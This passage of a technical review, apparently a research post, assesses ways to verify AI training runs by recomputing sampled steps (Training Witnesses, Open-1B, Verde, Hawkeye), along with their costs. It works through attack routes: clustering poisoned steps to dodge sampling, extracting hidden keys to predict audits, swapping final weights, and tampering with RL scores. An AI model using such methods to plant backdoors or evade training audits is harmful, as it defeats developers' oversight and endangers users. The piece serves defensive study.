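| 250 | 92% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 1% |

Such packing probably has a limit. Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-weight model with poisoned text, and they needed more of it when they concentrated it in fewer batches. They suspect that a model needs several successive updates on poisoned text to learn the backdoor. Training on clean data afterwards weakened the backdoors only slowly, so an attacker could improve the odds by poisoning a short stretch near the end of a run.

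Liu and Sharma also tried to defeat the weight fingerprint directly. They took an honestly trained model with 100 million weights and trained it to answer differently on chosen texts while behaving normally on others. At each step they removed the part of the update that would change the fingerprint. The attack could not change the answers on the chosen texts much without damaging the model's ordinary behaviour, and the fingerprint changed detectably in every case they report.

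That last result is surprising, because an update with that part removed should leave the fingerprint unchanged. The most likely explanation is rounding. The test counted differences as small as one part in 100,000, and rounding errors can build up to that level over many updates. If so, an attacker who corrected for rounding at the end might escape detection. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not settle the question. The working system also compares hashes of the sums, which match only when the sums are exactly equal, so it is unclear how it could allow for rounding.

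A released model has stronger protection than the fingerprint provides, because its record contains a hash of all the weights. Liu and Sharma do not report the more important test, which would be an attack that makes small hidden changes in one layer while training continues.

Training Witnesses compares its system with two others. One is the memorization test of Choi and colleagues, which was reasonably fast but could not reliably detect added text. As in the OVIG tests, the comparison appears to leave out the recomputation that normally accompanies the memorization test.

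Liu and Sharma also compare Training Witnesses with full checkpoint storage, citing *Probabilistic Audits for Verifiable Training and Outcome Improvement in Decentralized Learning* (Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia, 2026). With full checkpoint storage, the trainer copies out the complete state after every step, and an auditor later recomputes a sample of steps. On a model with 100 million weights and a single GPU, Training Witnesses slowed training far less for the same chance of detection. But copying everything at every step is the most demanding form of storage. ReplayAudit's less frequent checkpoints added very little to the running time, although its test fine-tuned only a small set of weights.

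### The program on the trainer's machine

In Training Witnesses, the trainer's own machine recomputes the sampled steps, whereas in SciCheck, ReplayAudit and OVIG someone other than the trainer does. The verifier in Training Witnesses checks only the signatures and the consistency of the records. It has no checkpoints from which to repeat a step, so it can rely on the records only if it trusts the program that writes them.

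Liu and Sharma protect that program with white-box cryptography, which scrambles software so that someone who can read and run it cannot extract the secret keys inside. They assume the trainer cannot imitate the program, copy its code for use elsewhere or change it without spoiling the records.

The sample is unpredictable only if the same assumption holds. The program uses a hash of the log to choose which steps to check, which would normally let a trainer try slightly different entries until the program skipped the false steps. Liu and Sharma prevent this by mixing a secret into the hash. A trainer who extracted the secret could work out whether the program would check a false step. Since 99 steps in 100 go unchecked, the first attempt would usually succeed, and when it didn't, the trainer could change the batch slightly to avoid the check.

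White-box cryptography has a poor record. At the 2024 WhibOx contest, programmers submitted software with a hidden signing key, and other contestants tried to extract it. They broke all 47 programs, and the strongest lasted almost five days. A team mostly from Germany's federal information security office broke 46 of them. Those programs were published as source code, which probably made them easier to analyse than the compiled program that Liu and Sharma distribute. But anyone can download that compiled program and study it for months before starting a training run.

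The recording program also runs inside the same Python process as the trainer's code. It checks its functions for signs of tampering, but Liu and Sharma call this protection "best-effort". They tested the system by asking Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data, and did not commission a professional security audit. Kimi K3 had not succeeded after eight hours, which shows that the task isn't trivial, but a skilled team would have far more time and could use stronger models.

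### If an intruder controls the machines

If an intruder takes over an honest developer's training cluster but the recording program remains intact, the intruder has a 1 per cent chance of being caught for one false step, the same as a dishonest trainer. Even so, the developer benefits from sending the records to an outside server during training, because an intruder who arrives late cannot rewrite the earlier part of the log.

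If the intruder breaks the program, the records offer no protection, because the intruder could sign invented results for every recomputed step and the developer would receive a valid certificate for a sabotaged model. This could be worse than having no certificate, since the developer might be persuaded not to look further.

The original step and its recomputation run on the same GPUs with the same drivers, so an intruder who put malware in a driver could alter both calculations in the same way. The results would match, and the check would miss the tampering. SolarWinds builds its software in separate environments to avoid this kind of shared failure.

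A developer could restore that separation by having a machine outside the cluster choose the steps and then sending them to it. For a run like Open-1B, 1 per cent of the steps is about 810, and their starting states total 13,000 GB. The outside machine could delete each state after checking it. Liu and Sharma do not propose this, but their method of checking during training would make it possible without storing the whole run.

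### A secure chip or a proof system instead

A secure chip could replace the scrambled program. Such a chip has a trusted execution environment, which AFTUNE also relies on, and can sign a statement identifying the software it has loaded. An intruder who controlled the operating system could then stop the training but not alter it unnoticed.

Nvidia's recent GPUs extend this protection to AI workloads. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory or the direct links between GPUs. The newer B100 encrypts both. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that running a language model in secure mode on the related B200 was 1 to 3 per cent slower with careful configuration and 30 to 40 per cent slower with standard settings.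 Part of the slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, so large training runs, which exchange gradients at every step, may slow down more.

Running the whole training program in secure mode would protect every step instead of 1 per cent of them. But the developer would have to trust the chip makers, and anyone with physical access to the servers might still defeat the protection, as Chuang and colleagues showed for Intel and AMD processors.

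Liu and Sharma's formal design also allows for a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly, but they chose the scrambled program for speed. If the proof covered only the hashing and record-keeping, the trainer could still supply invented weights, a problem that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues address with their network device. The proof could also cover the recomputed steps, but at the thousandfold slowdown that Xia and colleagues report for fine-tuning, proving 1 per cent of the steps would take ten times as long as the training.

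A proof system would also require a different way of choosing which steps to check. It can hide the trainer's secrets from the verifier, but the trainer runs it and could see any secret used to choose the steps, and so predict the sample. The random numbers would have to come from outside the trainer's control. Since the trainer already sends each record to the verifier, the verifier could reply with a fresh random number that decides whether to check that step. The trainer's machine would have to keep the state in memory until the reply arrived.

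## Open-1B: a training run that can be recomputed bit for bit

ReplayAudit requires matching chips, while OVIG avoids that requirement by keeping a tolerance. Since 2024, other researchers have looked for ways to make different chips produce identical bits. The most complete attempt is Open-1B, which the company Gensyn released in September 2026. Gensyn wants to build a network in which strangers' computers do machine-learning work, so it needs a way to check that work.

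### Recording how the trainer rounded

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the trainer computes each layer's output in 64-bit numbers, which hold more digits than the model needs, and then rounds it to 32 bits. Results from two GPUs usually differ only in the last few digits, so the rounding removes the difference.

Rounding fails to make the trainer's and verifier's results match when they lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose both machines round to whole numbers. If the trainer's GPU gets 2.49 and the verifier's gets 2.51, the trainer rounds to 2 and the verifier to 3. To prevent this, the trainer logs "down", and the verifier rounds down too. But the verifier can't copy the trainer's direction every time. If the trainer gets 2.99 and rounds up to 3, a verifier that gets 3.01 and also rounds up will end at 4. The trainer therefore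 logs a direction only for values near a boundary and marks the rest "ignore".

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights and fine-tuned GPT-2 on three types of Nvidia GPU. Every pair of GPUs produced identical weights with the log, but not with rounding alone. The work took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier.

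For ResNet-50, the log takes up about 96 MB per step, slightly more than the network's own weights. A run of 100 epochs, or about 78,000 steps, would produce about 7.5 terabytes. The verifier needed only about 25 of the 456 million entries in each step, but nobody knows how to predict which ones.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. A trainer who knew the verifier's type of GPU could find the roughly 25 values near a rounding boundary and choose which way to round each. About 34 million (2²⁵) different results for one step would then pass. These results differ only in their last digits and all use the declared data, so Srivastava, Arora and Boneh think a trainer could not plant a chosen backdoor this way, though they leave a full analysis to future work. A verifier should at least check that its own value is near a boundary before following a log entry, because otherwise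 the trainer could shift any value by one rounding unit.

### Verde: narrowing a dispute to one operation

Suppose a client gives the same training job to two trainers and their final hashes differ. At least one of them is wrong, and a referee with little computing power has to decide which. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe a procedure that takes advantage of the fact that both trainers started from the same weights:

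1. Each trainer sends the hashes of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differs.
2. Both trainers rerun the segment that ends there, with more closely spaced checkpoints, and send the new hashes. They repeat this until a single training step is left.
3. Each trainer lists every operation in that step, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation for which the lists differ.
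4. If the inputs differ, the referee traces them back to an earlier result that both trainers accepted. If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes the operation.

For a run of Open-1B's length, with 100 checkpoints in each round, the trainers would narrow the dispute from 80,957 steps to about 810, then to about 8, then to one. Each trainer would rerun about 1 per cent of the training. The referee's task takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

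Verde identifies which result is wrong, provided that at least one trainer is honest, whereas SolarWinds' staff have to find out for themselves which of two differing builds to trust. If both trainers return the same false result, there is no dispute and the error goes undetected. Arun and colleagues therefore warn against choosing trainers who might collude or who rent machines in the same data centre. The client also has to pay for at least two complete runs.

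The procedure works only if honest trainers get identical bits. Arun and colleagues object that rounding logs rely on the differences between GPUs' results always staying within the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee. They wrote RepOps instead, a software library that performs every sum in the same order on every chip. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum, so RepOps lets the GPU compute many entries at once but adds the terms within each entry one after another.

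Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67 per cent longer with RepOps than with standard software on an A100, and 374 per cent longer on the smaller T4. Each test used one GPU and 32-bit numbers. Developers usually train large models on many GPUs with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, for which modern chips have much faster circuits.

### Hawkeye: imitating the trainer's GPU

RepOps slows down every training run, even those nobody audits. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the trainer's software unchanged and has the verifier imitate the trainer's chip.

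Nvidia's GPUs multiply matrices in special circuits called Tensor Cores, and Nvidia does not fully document how these circuits add and round. Badash and colleagues worked out the details by feeding the circuits carefully chosen numbers. For example, to find how many digits a circuit keeps, they had it add 1, −1 and a small number, which they made smaller until it disappeared from the result.

They found that chips of Nvidia's Ampere generation add products in groups of eight, while those of the newer Hopper generation add sixteen at once and keep one more binary digit. Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. The difference can change an answer. Take the sum

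65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001,

which is exactly 0.002. Next to a number as large as 65,504, an Ampere chip drops anything below about 0.00195, so it loses both small terms and returns 0. A Hopper chip keeps amounts down to about 0.00098, so it returns 0.00195. (The paper reports 0.0020 for an A100, which is an Ampere chip, but its own rules give that result only for Hopper, so the label is probably a mistake.)

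The team wrote a program that follows these rules on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the GPUs' bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. But multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro. One step of a run like Open-1B's involves about as much arithmetic as 280,000 of these larger multiplications, which would take that processor about five months.

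Hawkeye would suit a referee in Verde better, because the referee recomputes only one operation. Badash and colleagues have not yet used it to run a complete model. Attention and other complex operations need more reverse engineering, and the program covers only three generations of Nvidia chips.

### One set of arithmetic rules for every chip

Gensyn extended RepOps and used it to train Open-1B on six machines, each with eight H100 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to repeat any step on one ordinary computer, whether it has an Nvidia GPU, an Apple GPU or only a standard processor. This requires more than fixing the order of additions, because chips differ in other ways.

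Many chips can multiply and add (a × b + c) in one operation, rounding once at the end, or in two operations, rounding after each. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088, so rounding once at the end gives 0.0088. Rounding the product first gives 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. RepOps always uses two operations.

Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers, known as subnormals, with zero, while Nvidia's GPUs and ordinary processors normally keep them. RepOps makes all chips replace subnormals with zero, because Apple's GPUs can't keep them.

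The same seed gives different random numbers on different chips, and on an Nvidia GPU the numbers can also depend on how the software divides the work. RepOps calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the millionth number is the same however many processors share the work. Open-1B needed reproducible random numbers for its starting weights.

To average three numbers, some software multiplies their sum by 1/3 instead of dividing it by 3. Rounded to three digits, 2 ÷ 3 is 0.667, but 2 × 0.333 is 0.666. To avoid this mismatch, the cluster and the verifier multiply by the same precomputed number.

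Most of Open-1B's matrix multiplications use 8-bit whole numbers, which the GPU can add in any order without changing the result, as in FoldAttention. RepOps trained the model about 1.8 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit floating-point numbers.

### One order for the data and the gradients

In ordinary training software, the number of GPUs affects which examples end up in which batch. Donaghy and colleagues therefore fix the order of the data before dividing it among the GPUs. The seed determines the order of the documents, which the software joins into one stream and cuts into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With 48 GPUs, the first GPU gets windows 0, 48, 96 and so on. With 24 GPUs, it would get windows 0, 24, 48 and so on, but the whole batch would still contain the same windows.

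The GPUs then have to combine their gradients. Nvidia's standard communication library adds them in an order that depends on the cluster's layout. When a single machine added the same gradients, the relative difference from the library's result was only about 10⁻¹¹, but any difference changes the hash.

The Open-1B cluster instead follows a fixed order. Each GPU adds up the gradients from its own share of the batch. Each machine then adds the totals from its eight GPUs, from first to last, and takes the average. With g₁ to g₆ for the averages from the six machines, the final sum is

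((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆).

A cluster can calculate the inner pairs at the same time, so this is faster than adding the six in a row. It is still slower than the standard method. In a separate test with six machines, combining the gradients took 3.5 times as long.

### Recomputing a cluster's step on one machine

An auditor with one GPU can repeat the work of all 48 by taking their roles in turn. For a step in the main part of the run, the audit software:

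1. loads the weights, optimizer state and data position from the start of the step
2. rebuilds the batch of 1,152 windows
3. takes the 24 windows that belonged to the first GPU, runs the model on four at a time and adds up the gradients
4. does the same for each of the other GPUs, adding each total to the running sum for its machine
5. averages the sum after every eighth GPU and combines the six averages in the order shown above
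6. updates the weights with AdamW and compares the hash with the published one.

The software keeps one running sum of gradients for the current machine and a few finished sums, which it can move to disk until it needs them. It therefore never has to hold 48 sets of gradients at once.

One H100 would take about 15 minutes to recompute a typical step, which took the cluster 28 seconds. This estimate uses the speed that Donaghy and colleagues measured on a single eight-GPU machine. A laptop or home computer would usually take much longer.

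The auditor also needs the training state from which the step began. The released checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so checking a random step requires recomputing about 50 steps on average. Recomputing the whole segment between two checkpoints makes more sense, and takes about 25 hours on an H100. Because the published hashes cover every step, this checks all 100 steps and shows where any mismatch begins.

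### What exactness cost

The run took 29.5 days, including 1.7 days lost to failures and other engineering problems. Donaghy and colleagues compared its speed with that of the same model in PyTorch, the standard training software, at 16-bit precision:

| Software | Tokens per second, 8 GPUs | Tokens per second, 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
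| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with hashing at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

According to the paper, reproducible training takes about five times as long as training with optimized PyTorch. That is the ratio on 48 GPUs without hashing. With hashing, which the actual run used, the ratio is 6.7. PyTorch could have processed the same 400 billion tokens in about four days.

The ratio on 48 GPUs may also understate the slowdown from RepOps, because the cluster had a slow network that held PyTorch back more than it held back RepOps. On a single machine, with no network involved, RepOps was 6.8 times slower even without hashing. This slowdown is much larger than the 67 per cent in the Verde tests, probably because those tests compared RepOps with PyTorch at 32-bit precision, which does not take full advantage of Tensor Cores.

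Hashing took about 6 seconds per step, or 5.6 days over the whole run. The cluster copied the training state from the GPUs to ordinary memory and hashed it there. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate nearly all of this time by hashing on the GPUs. The rest of the slowdown comes mainly from the arithmetic and will be harder to reduce.

Exactness also indirectly made the model worse. Training with 8-bit numbers saved time, but the loss ended about 0.2 higher than in the 16-bit PyTorch version. The slow software also limited how much data the team could train on. OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, was trained on ten times as much data and averaged 31.9 on a set of standard tests, compared with 25.4 for Open-1B.

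This overhead is specific to this software. DeepSeek reports very little slowdown from deterministic training, but its software only has to produce the same bits on matching hardware.

### Dividing the audit among volunteers

Recomputing the whole Open-1B run would take one H100 about 880 days. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many people each check a few steps and together cover the run. About 810 volunteers, each recomputing one segment on an H100, could finish in just over a day.

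Volunteers would have to coordinate to check every segment. If 810 volunteers each chose a segment at random, about 300 segments would remain unchecked because some volunteers would choose the same ones. Covering every segment this way would take about 5,900 audits on average. A public list of checked segments would avoid the duplication, but a volunteer could add a segment without recomputing it, and a dishonest trainer could do so under invented names.

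False alarms are easier to deal with than false approvals. If a volunteer reports a mismatch, anyone else can check the report by recomputing the same segment. A single honest auditor can therefore expose a bad segment, no matter how many others approved it, so several independent people should check each one.

No one, including Gensyn, appears to have published how many steps outsiders have recomputed. The team did check some steps itself. The run stopped and restarted several times, and after each restart the cluster repeated some steps from the last checkpoint, so the team could compare the new hashes with the old ones. These repeats can show that training was deterministic on the trainer's own cluster, but they can't replace an outside audit on different hardware.

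The auditors also depend on Gensyn's software. Donaghy and colleagues released the training code and an audit program, but RepOps is proprietary. If RepOps contained a fault or malicious code, the trainer and every auditor could get the same wrong result, just as separate builders using the same compromised compiler can produce identical malicious files. A second team could reduce this risk by writing its own version of RepOps from a full description of the arithmetic rules.

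Old versions of the software have to remain available too. Gensyn also uses RepOps in another product, which runs finished models and issues receipts that others can verify. An update changed the exact output of one operation, and the company now warns that some genuine older receipts may fail verification with the current version. An audit of Open-1B five years from now would likewise need software that follows the 2026 rules exactly.

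### What an exact match can settle

If auditors recompute every step and all the hashes match, the final weights came from the declared starting weights, data and settings. An undeclared document in any step would have changed the gradient and therefore the hash, and because the hashes must match exactly, even a small change would show. A full recomputation would therefore catch a single poisoned step, which a random sample usually misses.

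If auditors recompute the whole run, from the seed to the finished model, it doesn't matter when the trainer published the hashes. If they recompute only some segments, the timing matters, as it does in any spot-check, and each unchecked segment could still contain an undeclared change.

A mismatch is harder to interpret. It proves that the logged step differs from the declared one, but a single bit flipped by a faulty GPU would cause a mismatch just as a deliberate edit would. The size and location of the difference might help to tell them apart.

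Trainers can also influence the result without breaking the rules, for example by training with several seeds and releasing the model that suits them best. Open-1B's seed is 42, which programmers often use by convention, so it is less suspicious than an arbitrary number would be.

As with any recomputation, a match does not show that the declared data was safe. Open-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents, most of them web pages, from four public collections. Donaghy and colleagues relied mainly on filters the collections' makers had already applied. Any poisoned text or political bias that passed those filters is part of the declared data.

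Because the data is public and its order is fixed, a researcher who discovers a suspicious trigger phrase can search for the documents that contain it and find the training steps that used them. If a complete audit has succeeded and the phrase does not appear, no undeclared document can be the cause, so the researcher can concentrate on less obvious patterns in the declared data.

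## Whether sampled recomputation could replace a second build of a frontier model

SolarWinds repeats each build in full and compares the results. The systems for checking AI training differ in who repeats the work, how much they repeat and how closely the results must match:

| System | Who recomputes, and where | Share recomputed | Match | Largest model tested | Main added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
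| SolarWinds' parallel builds | The company, in a separate environment | All | Exact where the tools allow | Ordinary software | One more build |
| Proof-of-learning (2021) | An arbiter or client, on its own machines | About half with default settings | Tolerance | 23 million weights | The verifier's recomputation |
| Proof-of-training-data | A verifier who can see the data and weights | Suspicious segments and a few random ones | Tolerance | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training, before any recomputation |
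| SciCheck | Another scientist, on their own machine | 1.5 to 12% | Tolerance | 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining |
| ReplayAudit | The client or its auditor, on matching chips | 10 of 100 steps planned in the main test | Exact | 7 billion weights | Training 13 to 50% slower |
| OVIG | A committee, on several types of GPU | 5% | Tolerance | 4 billion weights, under 1% of them trained | 14% (estimate) |
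| AFTUNE | Secure hardware on the trainer's premises | The client decides | Tolerance | 14 billion weights | Training 11 to 36% slower |
| Training Witnesses | The trainer's own machine | 1% | Exact | 2 billion weights | Training up to 19% slower |
| Open-1B | Anyone, on almost any chip | Up to the whole run | Exact | 1.6 billion weights | Training takes 5 to 7 times as long |

No one appears to have tested any of these systems on a frontier model. The tests of ReplayAudit, OVIG and AFTUNE covered only fine-tuning. Training Open-1B took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. A frontier run can take 10²⁶, roughly 26,000 times as many.

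The odds of detection depend on the share of the run that the verifier recomputes, so they stay the same for larger runs. The engineering may be harder to scale. Donaghy and colleagues point out, for example, that low-precision training often relies on stochastic rounding, in which the software rounds numbers up or down at random so that the errors average out. Two runs will match only if they use the same random number for every rounding.

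### An intruder in an honest developer's cluster

Penalties designed to make shortcuts unprofitable would not deter an intruder who breaks into a developer's training cluster to plant a backdoor, because the intruder isn't trying to save computation.

This example favours recomputation as much as possible by assuming that the developer also has a verification cluster that the intruder has not reached, with clean copies of the code and data. It also assumes that training is deterministic, so the results should match exactly. The run has 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100, and the developer recomputes 10 of the 1,000 segments (1 per cent), chosen at random.

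### Altered training code

If the intruder changes the training program in a way that affects every step, the first segment the developer recomputes will fail, so a 1 per cent sample detects the change as well as a second run would.

Malicious code can be more selective. The Sunspot malware waited until one product was being compiled, replaced a source file, and then restored the original. Altered training code could behave normally for 99,900 steps and change the results in a single segment, which a 1 per cent sample would miss 99 times in 100.

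The verification cluster also needs an unaltered program. If the intruder changed the code in the developer's repository, both clusters would run the malicious version and their results would match. Compiling the training program takes very little computation compared with training, so the developer can protect that step with parallel builds, as SolarWinds does, but needs code review to protect the source. Developers also fix faults during long runs, so the log has to record which version of the code each segment used.

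### A few altered steps

An intruder can insert undeclared documents into a few batches. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were not enough to create a working backdoor, but 250 were. Those 250 averaged 1,680 tokens each and made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text of the largest model, which had 13 billion weights.

A 1 per cent check will probably catch documents scattered over 250 random steps. But an intruder who controls the cluster can put the altered steps next to each other. The odds then depend on whether the developer checks individual steps or whole segments:

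| Adjacent altered steps | Chance of detection, checking 1% of individual steps | Chance of detection, checking 1% of 100-step segments |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 92% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |

The last column assumes that the intruder fits the altered steps into as few segments as possible. Both methods recompute the same number of steps, but a segment is equally likely to be drawn whether it contains one altered step or a hundred.

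Concentrated poisoning of this kind has worked in experiments. Souly and colleagues took a model with 6.9 billion weights from halfway through its original training and trained it for another 100 to 300 steps on a mix of clean and poisoned text. It learned to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, and eventually did so almost every time. An attack of that length fits into one to three segments.

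Their main experiments did not include an attack confined to one step, and they suspect that a model needs several steps in a row to learn a backdoor. The 1 per cent in the table's last row is therefore a worst case that nobody has demonstrated with poisoned data.

However, an intruder who can write to the cluster's memory could avoid poisoning the data there by training a poisoned copy of the model elsewhere for as many steps as necessary. The intruder could then add the difference in weights to the original model between two training steps, and only the segment containing that change would fail if the developer recomputed it.

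The developer can improve the odds of catching an intruder by recomputing more of the end of the run, because clean training slowly weakens a backdoor, which gives the intruder a reason to act late. Suppose the developer recomputes the last 5 per cent of the run in full and a random 1 per cent of the rest, or about 6 per cent in all. To keep the chance of detection near 1 per cent, the intruder would have to act at least 5,000 steps before the end. Nobody has established whether a backdoor would survive that long in a frontier model. Souly and colleagues also call the evidence on whether backdoors survive later safety training inconclusive.

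### Poisoned data in the declared dataset

If the data that the developer declared is poisoned, a second run will reproduce the backdoor, just as a recomputed sample will. An attacker may be able to poison that data without breaking into the developer's systems. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the Wikipedia text that goes into training datasets, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a large public collection of training text. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to backdoor their 13-billion-weight model.

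An intruder inside the company could add documents to the dataset before the developer hashes it, and the hash would then cover the poisoned version. Hashing each source as soon as it arrives, and keeping the hashes on a separate system, would give the intruder less time to do this.

Recomputation still makes such an attack easier to investigate, because it limits the search to data the developer has kept. But searching it for a suspicious phrase may not be enough. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who taught models to give chosen responses to particular prompts without including either in the training data.

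### Swapped final weights

Replacing the finished model is the easiest kind of tampering to detect, and detecting it requires no sampling. Xia and colleagues include a hash of the final weights in ReplayAudit's sealed log. A developer can hash the weights on each server that runs the model and compare each hash with the one from the end of training. The developer should always recompute the last segment of training, because weights that an intruder changed just before the final hash would otherwise pass this comparison.

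Developers often convert a model to lower precision before release so that it costs less to run, and the converted file has a different hash from the original. An intruder could tamper with the conversion instead of the training. Converting a model takes far less computation than training it, so even for a frontier model, the developer can repeat the whole conversion in a separate environment and compare the files.

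### A flaw that both clusters share

Malware in a chip's driver or in a mathematical library could change the original run and the recomputation in the same way. A complete second run on the same type of machine would have this weakness too.

Exact matching makes the problem harder to avoid, because both sides need the same type of chip or, as with Open-1B, the same library. If the check allows a tolerance, the developer could use different chips and separately written software, but an intruder might hide small changes within it.

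A developer could combine the two approaches by recomputing the sample on matching machines and then repeating a few operations on unrelated hardware. Hawkeye, the program that imitates Nvidia's matrix circuits on an ordinary processor, could check some of the matrix multiplications this way. A few checks would expose a flaw that affects every multiplication, but they would probably miss one that occurs only occasionally.

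### Whether developers can afford to repeat a run

A full second run would reveal a single altered segment, which a small sample would probably miss. Recent figures suggest that a second run may be affordable for many frontier models, although the usual objection is that nobody can afford one.

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some with far fewer, according to a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish, reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread in which another participant notes that Anthropic's most capable models may have used more. The largest training run listed by the research group Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about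 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money with the formula

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it achieves 25 per cent of that and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. The cost could range from $120 million to $560 million with the speeds and prices that Denain and Wu use for ordinary training.

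Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Repeating the $225 million run would cost a little over 2 per cent of that. A second run of Grok 4's size would cost about $1.1 billion at the same rates. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

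The final training run is also a fairly small part of what developers spend on research. Most of the money goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. Denain and Wu estimate the share of research compute spending that went to final runs at three companies:

| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
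| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

At OpenAI's ratio, repeating every final run would have added about a tenth to its research compute bill. Denain and Wu warn that three companies are a small sample and that the estimates have wide margins of error. The OpenAI figure is also two years old, and the share may have changed since.

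A second build takes chips as well as money. To repeat a 10²⁶-operation run in 90 days, the developer would need about 52,000 H100s that could otherwise run experiments or serve customers. A company in a close race might refuse to give them up even though it could pay for them. But that would be a choice about priorities, and a developer that feared sabotage by a state could reasonably decide that the repeat was worthwhile.

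### A second run, a sample or every segment

A second run is useful for comparison only if training is deterministic, so the developer has to pay for determinism first. The estimates below are for the $225 million run and assume a slowdown of 5 per cent, which is within the range that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite:

| Method | Extra cost | Chance of recomputing one particular altered segment |
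|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training and a 1% sample | $14 million | 1% |
| Deterministic training and a 10% sample | $35 million | 10% |
| Deterministic training and every segment | $248 million | 100% |
| Deterministic training and a second run from start to finish | $248 million | 100% |
| Every segment, with a slowdown of five times, as for Open-1B | About $2 billion | 100% |

When 1 per cent of the run is recomputed, the recomputation itself costs about $2.4 million, and most of the extra cost is for determinism. Each further percentage point costs another $2.4 million or so and adds one percentage point to the chance of catching an intruder who alters one segment. Sampling is therefore cost-effective only against tampering that affects many segments.

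Recomputing every segment gives the same assurance as a second run from start to finish. The second run would arrive at the same final weights if the starting weights match the published seed, each segment begins where the last ended, and every segment passes. But the developer can recompute the segments in any order, so the verification cluster can start as soon as the first checkpoints exist, work on many segments at once and finish soon after training ends. If a segment fails, the developer also knows which 100 steps to investigate.

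The developer can also start with a small random sample and recompute more whenever chips are idle. It might have recomputed 20 per cent of the run by the release date, and it could finish the rest over the following year. It might then find a backdoor only after customers had begun using the model, but that would be better than never finding it.

### Storing the checkpoints of a trillion-weight model

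Recomputing segments in any order requires the developer to keep the checkpoints. For a hypothetical model with a trillion weights trained with AdamW, one checkpoint would take 10 terabytes at Open-1B's 10 bytes per weight, which includes the optimizer's moments. Some developers also keep a more precise, four-byte copy of each weight, which would raise this to 14 terabytes.

Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps of a 100,000-step run would take 10,000 terabytes. If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, that is $200,000 a month, which is very little compared with the cost of the training run. Saving the state after every step would take a million terabytes and cost about $20 million a month.

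The developer can avoid storing all these states by sending only the starting states of a random 1 per cent of steps to the verification cluster, which deletes each one after use. The transfers again total 10,000 terabytes, but spread over 90 days they average only 1.3 gigabytes per second. Sampling this way would give the better odds, shown in the earlier table, of catching a burst of altered steps.

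The training cluster must also send out a hash of the state after every step, before it learns which steps the developer will check. Otherwise the intruder could alter the weights between two checked steps. Liu and Sharma fingerprint every step for the same reason.

### When the model generates its own training data

Frontier models have a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores their attempts at a task and updates make successful behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless. An intruder who wants to change a model's behaviour therefore has good reason to attack this stage. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work that planted backdoors by poisoning human feedback, which some developers use to score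 answers.

Since the developer cannot hash the attempts in advance, the simplest solution is to log every attempt and its score, treat them as declared data and recompute only the updates. This would expose a false update but not a false score. An intruder could give high scores to attempts that show the unwanted behaviour, and every update would still match when recomputed.

The developer therefore has to check the attempts and scores as well:

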